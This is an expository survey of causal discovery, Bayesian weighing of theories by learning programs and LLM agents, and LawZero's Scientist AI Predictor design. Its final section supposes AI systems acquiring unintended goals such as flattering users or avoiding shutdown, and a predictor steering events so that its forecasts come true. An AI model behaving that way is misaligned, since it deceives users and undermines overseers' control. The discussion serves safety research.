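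Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the independent variables behind a set of separate, unlabelled pictures cannot be recovered without further assumptions. Let z be a list of two or more independent latent variables, with probability density p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … . They showed that infinitely many reversible functions f turn z into a new list, f(z), that has the same distribution as z, although each of its entries depends on every entry of z.

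For example, suppose a dataset contains pictures of a ball whose height z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and Gaussian, with the same mean and variance. A network that draws the ball from a and b can recover z₁ and z₂ from them and generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. The pictures therefore provide no evidence for choosing height and brightness over a and b. But a and b would make the network harder to audit, because increasing a alone makes the ball both rise and get brighter.

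Non-Gaussian latent variables help if the pixels are linear mixtures of them, but they don't help here, because the theorem allows nonlinear mixtures and covers non-Gaussian distributions such as the uniform. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables.

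The theorem does not rule out disentanglement under assumptions that happen to suit the real world. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that the proof covers only independent latent variables, though a similar result probably holds for dependent ones. This restriction matters for finding causes because when one variable causes another, the two are generally dependent.

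World models can usually learn from more than separate pictures. Suppose someone changes only the ball's brightness. One variable changes in the original description, but both a and b change in the mixed one. If each intervention affects only one latent variable, this rules out the mixed description. Changes over time can also help separate height from brightness. If the height drifts slowly while the brightness flickers, a and b will each show some of both, and a method can look for variables with distinct patterns over time.

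*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) collects the main theorems of this kind. Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used pairs of observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention, with all other random factors held fixed. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) did not need pairs and allowed almost any nonlinear relationship between latent variables and pixels, but required the relationships among the latent variables to be linear and Gaussian. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) relaxed that requirement too. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) extends the theory to data from several environments. Even when such methods succeed, the order and scale of the variables are typically arbitrary, so a person still has to work out which number is the water level and what its units are.

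These theorems mostly assume unlimited data. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) gives guarantees for finite samples, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of latent variables. This is plausible because, if each environment disturbs many variables at once, ten environments allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of which environments disturb a variable, enough to give each of a thousand variables its own pattern. The method doesn't need to know which variables each environment disturbed. However, it assumes that the observations are linear mixtures of the latent variables, which fails for images of a moving ball because pixel values are not a linear function of the ball's position.

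Researchers disagree about how much recovering the true variables matters. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that science depends on finding reusable mechanisms, with causal representation learning as one ingredient, and that accurate prediction alone is not discovery. Murphy scores models on their predictions for new experiments, since different latent mechanisms can give similar answers. As with MuZero, accurate predictions may be enough for a planner but not for someone who wants to interpret the model.

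### Gene networks

Cells provide one of the largest real tests of causal discovery, because biologists can turn down one gene at a time and measure the others. CausalBench uses two such experiments, each with about 163,000 human cells. Biologists turned down 622 genes in one experiment and 383 in the other. A method takes the measurements and returns a list of links from one gene to another.

Nobody knows the true network, so Chevalley and colleagues checked the lists against biological databases and held-out experiments. If a method links gene A to gene B, turning down A should change B, and the method scores higher the more B changes. If it finds no path from A to B, turning down A should not affect B. Most methods performed poorly with so many genes. Those that used the experiments did no better than those that used only undisturbed cells, contrary to theory and to earlier results on simulated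 data.

The problem was partly with the methods. After a public contest, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, reported much better scores from new methods that made real use of the experiments. One of the best, Mean Difference, simply compares the average activity of each gene with and without the intervention. Neither this method nor the experimental scores can distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other genes, so the scores favour methods that find large effects, whether direct or indirect. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method can predict what turning down a gene will do, but weaker evidence that it has found the network.

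Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, examined why success in simulations does not carry over to real data. On clean simulated data with ten genes, the causal methods AVICI and DCDI scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1, while Mean Difference scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did better than the causal methods. On real melanoma cells, the methods hardly agreed. With all 221 usable genes included, no two networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined links. Real genes also break common assumptions, because they form feedback loops, which many methods cannot represent, and the data may omit shared causes.

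A neural world model of the cell could in principle replace some of the laboratory work. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that filling in missing experiments with a model's predictions helped existing methods miss fewer causal links. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, got worse results when they fed the predictions of four such models into causal discovery programs. Three of the models did not significantly beat a simple linear method trained only on undisturbed cells. The best, STATE, reached an F1 score of 0.462, where 1 would mean finding every real link and no false ones. The models tended to predict similar, widespread responses to different interventions, which reduces the differences that causal discovery depends on.

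### Language models that run experiments

Language models can choose experiments as well as analyse them. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a made-up laboratory. Each test has a new hidden structural causal model, which links properties of a crystal, such as its temperature and radiation, to its resonance frequency. The language model reads some earlier measurements, adjusts one crystal and observes what changes. It then predicts the frequency of a second crystal and writes down the causal graph and the equation for frequency. An adjustment changes a property's baseline but leaves its usual causes active, unlike do(X = 2), which sets the property to 2 regardless of its causes.

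With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of tests, but its graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could combine observation with experiments, its predictions fell to 80% correct and its graph score rose to 0.80. An agent can predict the frequency correctly even if the rest of its graph is wrong, because the second crystal's other properties are all visible and the prediction needs only the equation for frequency. The boiler models likewise gave the same prediction for a logged reading of X = 2. The wrong arrows would matter more to a user who wanted to change the frequency.

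Agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of the permitted experiments unused in both successful and failed runs. CausaLab's web page, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, reports that final theories matched the agent's own data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% in failed ones. Asking the smaller GPT-5-mini to check its theory against its data before answering raised its success on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. A human auditor could do the same check, since it doesn't require knowing the true causes.

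Newer models do better, at least on simple systems. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, agents have a budget for observations and experiments, and must find the direct causes of one outcome. A controlled experiment changes one candidate while holding the others fixed, which removes indirect effects. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of causes every time, without instructions to run controlled experiments. Three weaker models also ran them when given written instructions, but found exactly the right set only 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

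Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors in their linear tests to poor experiments rather than poor reasoning about the results. That figure ignores the observations that agents had bought. The share falls to 31.3% in their appendix, which credits an agent with any correct answer that a standard statistical analysis could have extracted from those observations. In most of the other cases, the agent already had the evidence but didn't use it. A short script that ran this analysis solved 98.7% of trials on five of the problems, while six language models together solved a third of their trials with larger budgets. The script relies on there being no hidden variables, which the benchmark guarantees but a real plant would not.

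*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder and more practical task. Output has fallen in a simulated greenhouse, data centre or similar system, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. The system has about 25 controls, whose causal roles are assigned at random so that the agent can't rely on textbook knowledge. Some of the data are confounded or filtered. To pass, the agent must explain the causes well enough and recommend a repair that recovers at least 90% of the best achievable improvement. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

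GPT-6 Astra repaired 83% of faults whose hidden cause could be reached through a single setting, but only 6% of faults with two independent causes. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. When agents tried a repair that worked, they almost always recommended it.

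## How can a learner weigh many causal theories at once?

A program that reports only its best-fitting causal model can be confident and wrong, because other models may fit almost as well and predict something quite different. A Bayesian learner gives every theory a probability and updates all of them as data arrive:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data).

P(theory) is the *prior*, the theory's probability before the data, and P(theory | data) is the *posterior*. P(data) is the same for every theory and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

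### The boiler again

Three models fit the boiler log equally well: pressure X causes temperature Y, Y causes X, or a hidden variable H causes both. If each starts with a probability of one third, each still has one third after a billion log entries. Suppose someone then sets X to 2 and measures Y at 1.5. Under the first model, Y follows a bell curve centred on 1.6 with standard deviation 0.6, and the height of that curve at 1.5 is about 0.66. Under the other two, the curve is centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and its height at 1.5 is about 0.13. Dividing each height by the sum of all three gives a posterior probability of 0.72 for "X causes Y" and 0.14 for each rival.

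Suppose the plant needs Y to be above 0.4 the next time someone sets X to 2. Under the best model alone, the chance of falling short is about 2%. Averaging over all three models, weighted by their posteriors, gives about 20%, because pressure has no effect on temperature in the other two. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to learn a posterior instead of a single graph, which can assign the wrong probabilities to its predictions, especially when data are scarce.

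The posteriors are now 0.72 for "X causes Y", 0.14 for "Y causes X" and 0.14 for the hidden cause. Setting X to 2 again and getting another Y of 1.5 would raise "X causes Y" to 0.93, but only setting Y can separate the other two theories. If someone set Y to 2 instead and X came out at 0.3, the posteriors would move to about 0.81, 0.03 and 0.16, respectively.

This example is easy partly because we knew the strength of each effect. Usually the learner must also average over the unknown strengths, θ:

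P(data | theory) = ∫ P(data | theory, θ) P(θ | theory) dθ.

This average is the theory's *evidence*. A complicated theory that fits well for only a few values of θ has low evidence, so complexity counts against a theory unless it improves the fit enough.

### Too many graphs to score

Two variables allow only three causal graphs without loops: no arrow, or one arrow in either direction. The hidden cause H would be a third variable, and three variables allow 25 graphs. Five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer more than 130 years to score at a billion graphs a second. The evidence for even one graph can be hard to compute, because its integral has an exact formula only for a few kinds of model, such as those with linear effects and Gaussian noise.

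Practical methods therefore draw a sample of theories in which each theory's frequency roughly matches its posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, moves from graph to graph by adding or removing arrows. It can take a very long time to get from one group of well-fitting graphs to another if all the graphs in between fit the data badly.

### Building graphs one arrow at a time

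Deleu and colleagues instead used a *generative flow network*, which learns to build graphs step by step, producing each one with probability proportional to its score. The score is R(G) = P(G) × P(data | G), which equals the posterior multiplied by the unknown constant P(data). Their program, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with no arrows. At each step it either stops or adds an arrow that doesn't complete a loop. A neural network supplies the probability of each choice.

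Let G′ be the graph G with one more arrow. Training pushes the network's choices towards satisfying, for every such pair,

R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′).

Here P_B(G | G′) is the probability of getting back to G by deleting one arrow of G′ at random. This factor corrects for the many ways of building a graph, since k arrows can be added in k! orders. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right, averaged over many steps. If the loss reaches zero for every pair G and G′, the program samples every graph with exactly the right probability.

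With two variables, we can check this by hand. Suppose the graph with no arrow scores 2 and each of the two graphs with an arrow scores 9, so the correct probabilities are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. A network produces these probabilities if it stops immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise adds one of the two arrows with equal probability. After adding an arrow it has to stop, because the other arrow would complete a loop. The left side of the condition is then 9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the right side is 2 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.9. This check uses only the scores of neighbouring graphs, so it avoids adding up the scores of all graphs, which is infeasible with ten variables.

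With five variables, the researchers could still compute the exact posterior, so they checked the program against it using 100 data points from each of 20 random graphs. The program's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. On simulated problems with 20 and 50 variables, the program was competitive with other methods, though its results varied more with 50 variables.

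The program did much worse on real data. From 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, it sampled graphs that differed from the biologists' consensus graph by 22.9 arrows on average. The consensus graph has only 17 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have been closer. An empty graph would also have been closer than the results of all six competing methods. The consensus may be incomplete, but these results give little reason to trust the arrows in the sampled graphs.

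Interventions helped the program rank true arrows above false ones. Its score rose from 0.54 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, when it used 5,400 measurements from conditions that included six interventions. Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy had earlier computed the exact arrow probabilities for these proteins and scored 0.82, so a better approximation would have helped too.

An approximate posterior can also leave out plausible alternative theories. One competing method, BCD Nets, produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples from the protein posterior. DAG-GFlowNet produced many, including different graphs from the same Markov equivalence class, which the data cannot distinguish. However, DAG-GFlowNet is harder to train on large datasets, because adding one arrow can change the score enormously. It also assumes that the data include every relevant variable, so it could never include the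 boiler's hidden fuel supply in a graph.

The next version learns the strengths along with the arrows. In *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023) first build a graph and then draw a set of strengths, θ, for it, using the score P(data | G, θ) × P(θ | G) × P(G). This avoids the integral over θ, so each causal rule can be as flexible as a neural network. The method compared favourably with existing ones on simulated and real data. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) places this work in a general theory of sampling objects built piece by piece. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of both papers, has since made posteriors over theories central to Scientist AI, a proposal for an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

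### A population of programs

A graph is a limited way to write down a theory. A program can also express delays, feedback, thresholds and hidden quantities, but there is no complete list of programs to search. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, use a language model to write candidate programs and *sequential Monte Carlo* to weigh them. Their method, ModelSMC, keeps a population of simulators and repeats three steps:

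1. *Resample.* If a few programs hold most of the weight, replace programs of low weight with copies of better ones.
2. *Revise.* Leave some programs unchanged. For each of the others, ask the language model for a new version, and show it the program's recent ancestors and comments on how they did.
3. *Weigh.* Run each new program many times with different parameter values, estimate how probable it makes the real data, and set its weight in proportion.

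The learner decides whether to resample based on the *effective sample size*, 1 / Σw², where w is each program's weight. Four programs with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, so they are equivalent to only about two equally weighted programs.

Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges on the true posterior as the population grows. The proof requires exact likelihoods, bounded weights, and a language model that has some chance of writing every program with nonzero posterior probability. Real runs use estimated likelihoods and populations far too small for a limit theorem to give much assurance. The prior is also unusual because it is the distribution of programs the language model tends to write, which nobody has specified or can easily inspect.

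In one test, the researchers took a published simulator of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced its rule for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to recover the rule from measurements taken at five times on each of four diets. In every run, it put most of the weight on a narrow family of rules close to the published one. That is impressive for so little data, although the language model may well have been trained on text about aldosterone.

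In another test, it added ion channels to a standard neuron model to match ten real recordings. A slow potassium current called the M-current ranked first in nine of ten runs. But several choices of a second channel explained the data about equally well, which a program that returned only one model would not have shown.

On all three of the paper's main tasks, the best program from a typical run with a population fitted the data less well than the program from a simpler version that kept revising a single program. Wahl and colleagues describe the performance as comparable. The reason to keep a population is that it shows which parts of a theory the data support.

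### The Model Discovery Agent

Kevin Murphy's Model Discovery Agent also chooses which experiments to run. It starts with a few measurements and a pool of candidate models, some supplied by hand and some by a language model (GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests). It then loops until it has run as many experiments as it is allowed.

First, it fits each model's parameters and computes the model's weight. The thorough way is to estimate the evidence by sampling. The quick way, which the chemistry and glucose tests use, is the Bayesian information criterion:

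BIC = N ln(RSS / N) + C ln N, with weight ∝ e^(−BIC/2).

N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors and C is the number of adjustable parameters. With 20 measurements, an extra parameter has to reduce RSS by about 14% to offset its penalty.

Next, it looks for the experiment on which the candidates disagree most. The ideal measure is the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Murphy uses a cheaper substitute,

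V = Σ p(m) (μ_m − μ̄)²,

where p(m) is the weight of model m, μ_m is its predicted result and μ̄ is the weighted average prediction. For the boiler with posteriors of 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14, V is about 0.52 for setting X = 2 and 0.31 for setting Y = 2. The agent would therefore set the pressure again, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the first model is right.

Finally, the agent runs the experiment and refits the models. If even the leading model has large errors, the agent asks the language model for new candidates, providing the data and, where available, a record of where the current models fail. It scores the new candidates on all the data so far and discards the weakest models. The language model only proposes structures, and ordinary numerical code does the fitting, weighing and choosing.

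Murphy tested the agent mainly on three sets of simulated systems.

| Benchmark | Systems | Starting experiments | Chosen experiments | What the agent must predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 57 enzyme reactions | 3 | 22 | Reaction rates under new conditions |
| GlucoseBench | 30 virtual patients | 2 | 4 | Glucose and insulin after 12 new combinations of meals and doses |
| NeuronBench | 6 neurons | 2 | 8 | Spike counts and voltages under 24 new patterns of current |

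In ChemBench, the agent controls seven inputs: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. Nine of the worlds follow standard rate laws from the starting pool, and 48 follow compound laws outside it. A run passes if its predictions for new conditions are accurate enough. The agent passed 74.9% of runs after 20 experiments and 78.4% after 25. LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations, passed 15.8% at both points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM-AutoSciLab, whose developers used larger budgets.

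After 15 experiments, letting the language model propose laws raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points over a version limited to the nine standard laws. Both versions passed every run in the nine worlds where the true law was already in the pool. In a separate test on 12 worlds, choosing experiments by disagreement cut the error to about a third of the error with random experiments.

The agent can pass without finding the right law. Murphy shows three examples of the laws it proposed after 15 experiments. In the simplest, the agent recovered the textbook Michaelis–Menten law, kEC/(K + C), where E is the amount of enzyme and C is the concentration of the substance it acts on. In the second, the true law also included the effects of an inhibitor and temperature. The agent found this whole law but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, for a second substance, the product and acidity.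 It still passed, but someone who read its law would wrongly conclude that the reaction depends on all three.

In the third example, the true rate was kECᵃ, which keeps rising with concentration. The agent chose kECⁿ/(Kⁿ + Cⁿ), which levels off, and failed. LLM-AutoSciLab passed with a formula close to the true power law.

**GlucoseBench** uses virtual patients from a simulator of type 1 diabetes. US regulators accepted the simulator's original version in place of animal trials for early tests of insulin control. Each patient has 13 hidden quantities. The agent sees noisy glucose readings every five minutes and insulin readings every fifteen, and chooses the size and timing of meals and insulin doses. It then predicts the results of new choices for the same patient, given the first 45 minutes.

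The agent predicted glucose much better than the other methods, which included simple statistical models and a language model that answered directly from the data. On insulin, which is easier to predict, the simple statistical models did just as well. For one patient, the agent switched after three episodes from a model with four hidden quantities to one with six, adding a delay in how insulin spreads and a lag in the glucose sensor. These additions are sensible, but a language model named the quantities, and Murphy warns that the names do not show that the quantities correspond to real physiology.

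Each neuron in NeuronBench is a standard spiking cell with one added mechanism. Five of these mechanisms are unusual and one is from the textbook. The cell's ion channels open and close at random, so the same current can produce different spikes. Over the whole series of experiments, models that included this randomness had errors 29% or 20% as large as those of models that left it out, depending on the fitting method.

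Ignoring the randomness can also lead to the wrong theory. In a simplified choice between two mechanisms, a calculation that left out channel noise favoured the wrong one when the cell had about 1,000 channels or fewer, while one that included the noise favoured the right mechanism at every level tested. However, the main results measure only prediction error, so they don't show how often the agent identified the extra mechanism.

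### When every candidate is wrong

Posterior probabilities are relative to the candidate theories. If the true theory isn't among them, the probabilities still add up to 1, and more data can make the learner more certain of a false theory.

Suppose the boiler's pressure raises its temperature by only 0.35 per unit, and a hidden cause accounts for the rest of the correlation. Setting X = 2 then gives readings of Y that average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The first model predicts readings close to 1.6, so it loses much of its probability whenever a reading falls far below that. After ten trials, its posterior will typically be around one in 12,000. None of the three models is right, but nearly all the probability goes to the two in which pressure has no effect on temperature.

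The remedy is to check the leading theory directly against the data, as well as against its rivals. Under both surviving models, the average of ten readings should be 0, give or take 0.32. An average of 0.7 is suspicious, but it could be due to chance. After 40 trials the margin is 0.16, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for such an average. In this example, the posterior becomes concentrated well before the check becomes conclusive.

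The Model Discovery Agent has such a check, and one of its ChemBench runs shows that the check can help but can also come late. After eight experiments, one law fitted the data well and had more than 90% of the weight, so the agent cut its pool from 14 candidates to six. That weight measured confidence in the law only relative to the others proposed so far. After 15 experiments, the fit had become poor enough to trigger a request for new laws. One of these became the leading law, and the error fell sharply.

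The glucose test is a more extreme case. For one patient, a single model held 99.81% of the weight after six episodes. But every candidate was false, because the agent's models can have at most six hidden quantities and the simulator has 13. The leading model might still be a good approximation, which is what the benchmark tests, but an auditor should not read 99.81% as the probability that the model is true.

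Murphy acknowledges several limits. The agent reserves no probability for theories nobody has proposed. Its check uses the median error, so a single failed prediction may not trigger a search even if it is the most informative result so far. The language model also sets the allowed range for each parameter, sometimes after seeing the data. A narrow range around the values that already fit makes a theory's evidence look stronger than it is. Murphy suggests using physical knowledge to set the ranges before seeing the data, or scoring each new theory only on data that arrive after it is proposed.

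### Giving established science its share

At level 2 of their scale, Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking that established scientific models get enough credence. This is much easier than reading every theory the learner considers, and there is also a mathematical reason to think it is worthwhile.

Suppose an established model m has prior probability w. The learner's probability for any set of data is an average over all its theories, so

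P(data) ≥ w × P(data | m).

The learner's log loss on each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. However much data there is, its total log loss can exceed that of theory m by at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of m. With w = 0.01 the limit is about 4.6, which averages less than 0.005 per prediction over 1,000 predictions. So a learner that gives a good theory even a 1% prior cannot do much worse than that theory for long.

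The guarantee applies only to an exact average over theories, so a program that prunes its pool may delete the established model before the data favour it. The guarantee also covers only the data the learner receives. A learner trained on the boiler's log could match the best model's predictions on that log perfectly and still assign most of its probability to theories that are wrong about what happens when someone sets the pressure.

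The programs above have mixed results on the check. ChemBench's nine standard laws are in the agent's pool from the start, and the agent passed every run in which one of them was true. ModelSMC put most of its weight on rules close to the published kidney mechanism. But in GlucoseBench, the established model is the 13-quantity simulator itself, which is too large for the agent's pool. The agent therefore assigns it zero credence, despite making good predictions. DAG-GFlowNet similarly assigns zero credence to any theory with a feedback loop or a hidden common cause.

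When theories are written as programs, the same law can take many forms, and a learner may split its weight among them. If an established law appears to have only 2% of the weight, the learner may have given it too little weight or split its weight among twenty versions. The auditor needs the total, which means recognising programs that look different but make the same predictions. ModelSMC has no built-in measure of similarity between programs, and Wahl and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,445 of them into families. The Model Discovery Agent removes exact duplicates but doesn't merge laws that are nearly equivalent.

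## What is the Scientist AI proposal, and what would make its predictions trustworthy?

Scientist AI would extend the Bayesian weighing of theories from boilers and enzymes to any question people can put into words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. Companies train today's language models first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Either stage could produce goals that nobody intended, such as flattering users or avoiding shutdown. Scientist AI would have no goals. The 2025 design combined a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Scientists could use it to speed up research, and companies could use it to check what their AI agents are about to do.

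Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented the mathematical case a year later. This version centres on a neural network called the *Predictor*. A second learned model, the *Explainer*, generates statements relevant to a question.

### A world model made of statements

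The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In one of LawZero's examples, y is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05. Each statement that has a definite truth value counts as a variable, equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Most of these variables are latent, meaning nobody has observed whether the statement is true.

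The Predictor's target is the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is a dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior. The prior covers structural causal models written as programs, and would typically favour short ones. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible, so training can only push Q towards it, as with the approximate methods in the last section. The Predictor doesn't come with a list of its theories. An auditor learns about them by asking how probable various statements are.

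### One query, from forum post to refusal

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user submits the claim that a three-step recipe (X, Y and Z) will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns the claim a probability of 55%, and the predicted risk of harm from releasing that answer is 30%. The other numbers below are made up to show how the steps fit together.

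Before training, a program sorts every record into one of two kinds. It treats direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results as facts. It treats everything else as a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If someone wrote on a forum that step Y works at room temperature, the dataset records only that this person wrote it, and whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable.

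Suppose the Predictor would give that claim a probability of 0.5 without the post, and that people like this poster make such a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The post then raises the probability to 0.6. If the dataset had recorded the claim itself as a fact, the probability would have been 1.

*Explaining.* The Explainer proposes "Step Y works at room temperature" as relevant to the query. The Predictor gives the recipe a 0.85 chance of success if this statement is true and 0.10 if it is false. Averaging gives

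0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55.

A real query might need many statements, so the system would sample sets of them and average the results. It can instead take an answer directly from the network.

*Checking for harm.* Designers choose a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and the probability if the system withholds it. The system then compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the risk is 30% with the answer and 1% without it, the log-odds increase by 3.75. That is well above any sensible threshold, so the user receives "noprediction" instead of 55%.

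This check relies on silence being the safe choice. It might not be in a medical emergency, and Bengio and colleagues leave such cases for separate analysis.

Publishing a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Suppose people stock up on flour when they see a published probability q that a shop will run out, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 0.2 stays correct after publication. The Predictor handles this by treating its published answers as interventions. If several forecasts would stay correct after publication, separate code has to choose between them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm.

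### Training without a stake in the outcome

LawZero requires *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. Its example of the risk is a footballer on the Brazil team who has predicted a loss and can make the prediction come true by playing badly. Training compares the Predictor's probabilities with a fixed dataset. Developers may not choose between versions of the network by how accurate each version's forecasts proved after release, because that could favour a version that influences events to match its forecasts. They can, however, record those outcomes and add them to the dataset for a later training run.

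The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally probable under the prior, swapping them should make no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that moves left or right along a line, where published forecasts affect each step. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry cannot steer the particle towards +5 from both sides, but it can still steer the particle towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse.

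### The safety theorem

A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It states that at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

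R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

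The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages each, and the Predictor wrongly passes every message. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C should be small because training gives no signal favouring dangerous Predictors.

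The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends entirely on treating errors as independent, which the paper does only for illustration. Neural networks apply what they learn across many inputs, so one mistaken belief can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of Predictors underestimated slow psychological harm in general, the fraction that passed every message could be close to 1%. The paper's appendix includes a version of this caveat: dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the loss is insensitive to the errors that matter.

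Researchers can't currently compute C or R. They could search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, especially since random networks almost never have losses as low as trained ones.

The wider safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe to use with the harm check. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this, because small increases in risk can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is low enough to pass the check, and the increases add up, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%.

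Several dangers fall outside the theorem:

- **Honest errors.** The Predictor may make uncoordinated mistakes because it had too little data or computing power. The accuracy results say that overconfident answers become rare with enough training, but the rare questions that remain could be important ones.
- **The gap between the posterior and the truth.** The theorem measures danger using P_n, not the real world. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may rate it as unlikely, and a Predictor that overlooks it won't count as dangerous.
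- **Misuse.** People may use honest predictions to do harm, or tamper with the dataset.
- **Larger systems.** The theorem covers one Predictor, and not an agent built on top of it or several Predictors that interact.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, also describes it as a formal case that depends on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

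### What still has to be designed

Much of the design consists of requirements that a future system would have to meet.

| Part | What the design requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the data | Mark every record as a fact or a communication act | A complete algorithm |
| Training objective | A loss that only the exact posterior reduces to zero, with enough weight on safety questions | A specific loss that works at this scale |
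| Explainer | When a query involves someone's claim, include the truth of that claim as a latent variable | A tested way to find the other statements that matter |
| Training process | Ignore the consequences of answers, and do not make dangerous Predictors much more common | A way to certify either property |
| Harm check | Compare the risk of answering with the risk of silence | A definition of harm, and a rule for adding up risk over many answers |

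The first row is harder to apply than it may look. A thermometer reading is a direct measurement, but a reading quoted in a newspaper is the newspaper's claim. If the sorting program confuses the two, training can treat a false claim as certain. The design reduces this risk by recording anything doubtful as a communication act.

### What an auditor could inspect

The Explainer's statements only partly account for an answer. When the system averages over them, as it did for the toxin query, an auditor can redo the sum and see that changing the 0.6 changes the result. But the 0.6, the 0.85 and the 0.10 each come from a neural network, and the 0.85 might depend on an assumption about step Z that no statement mentions. The 2025 proposal would let people ask for the reasons behind each step of an argument, but every chain of reasons ends in a number that the network produced directly. If the system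 answered without using the Explainer, an explanation written afterwards played no part in producing the answer.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a misleading explanation is hard to sustain, because training penalises inconsistent probabilities. They concede that the network might still encode beliefs that never appear in its statements, so the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model has learned but does not output).

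The statement "the water is safe" might also come to mean "officials would say the water is safe" inside the Predictor. The two meanings agree in most records but differ when officials are wrong, which is when an honest prediction would be most valuable.

The argument for expecting statements to have their ordinary meanings is that each one has to fit many kinds of evidence. "The water is safe" should help explain laboratory results, hospital admissions and press releases in several languages. A hidden meaning would usually explain this evidence less well or take more information to describe. This argument is reasonable where measurements are plentiful, but weaker for questions about people's intentions, which nobody can measure directly.

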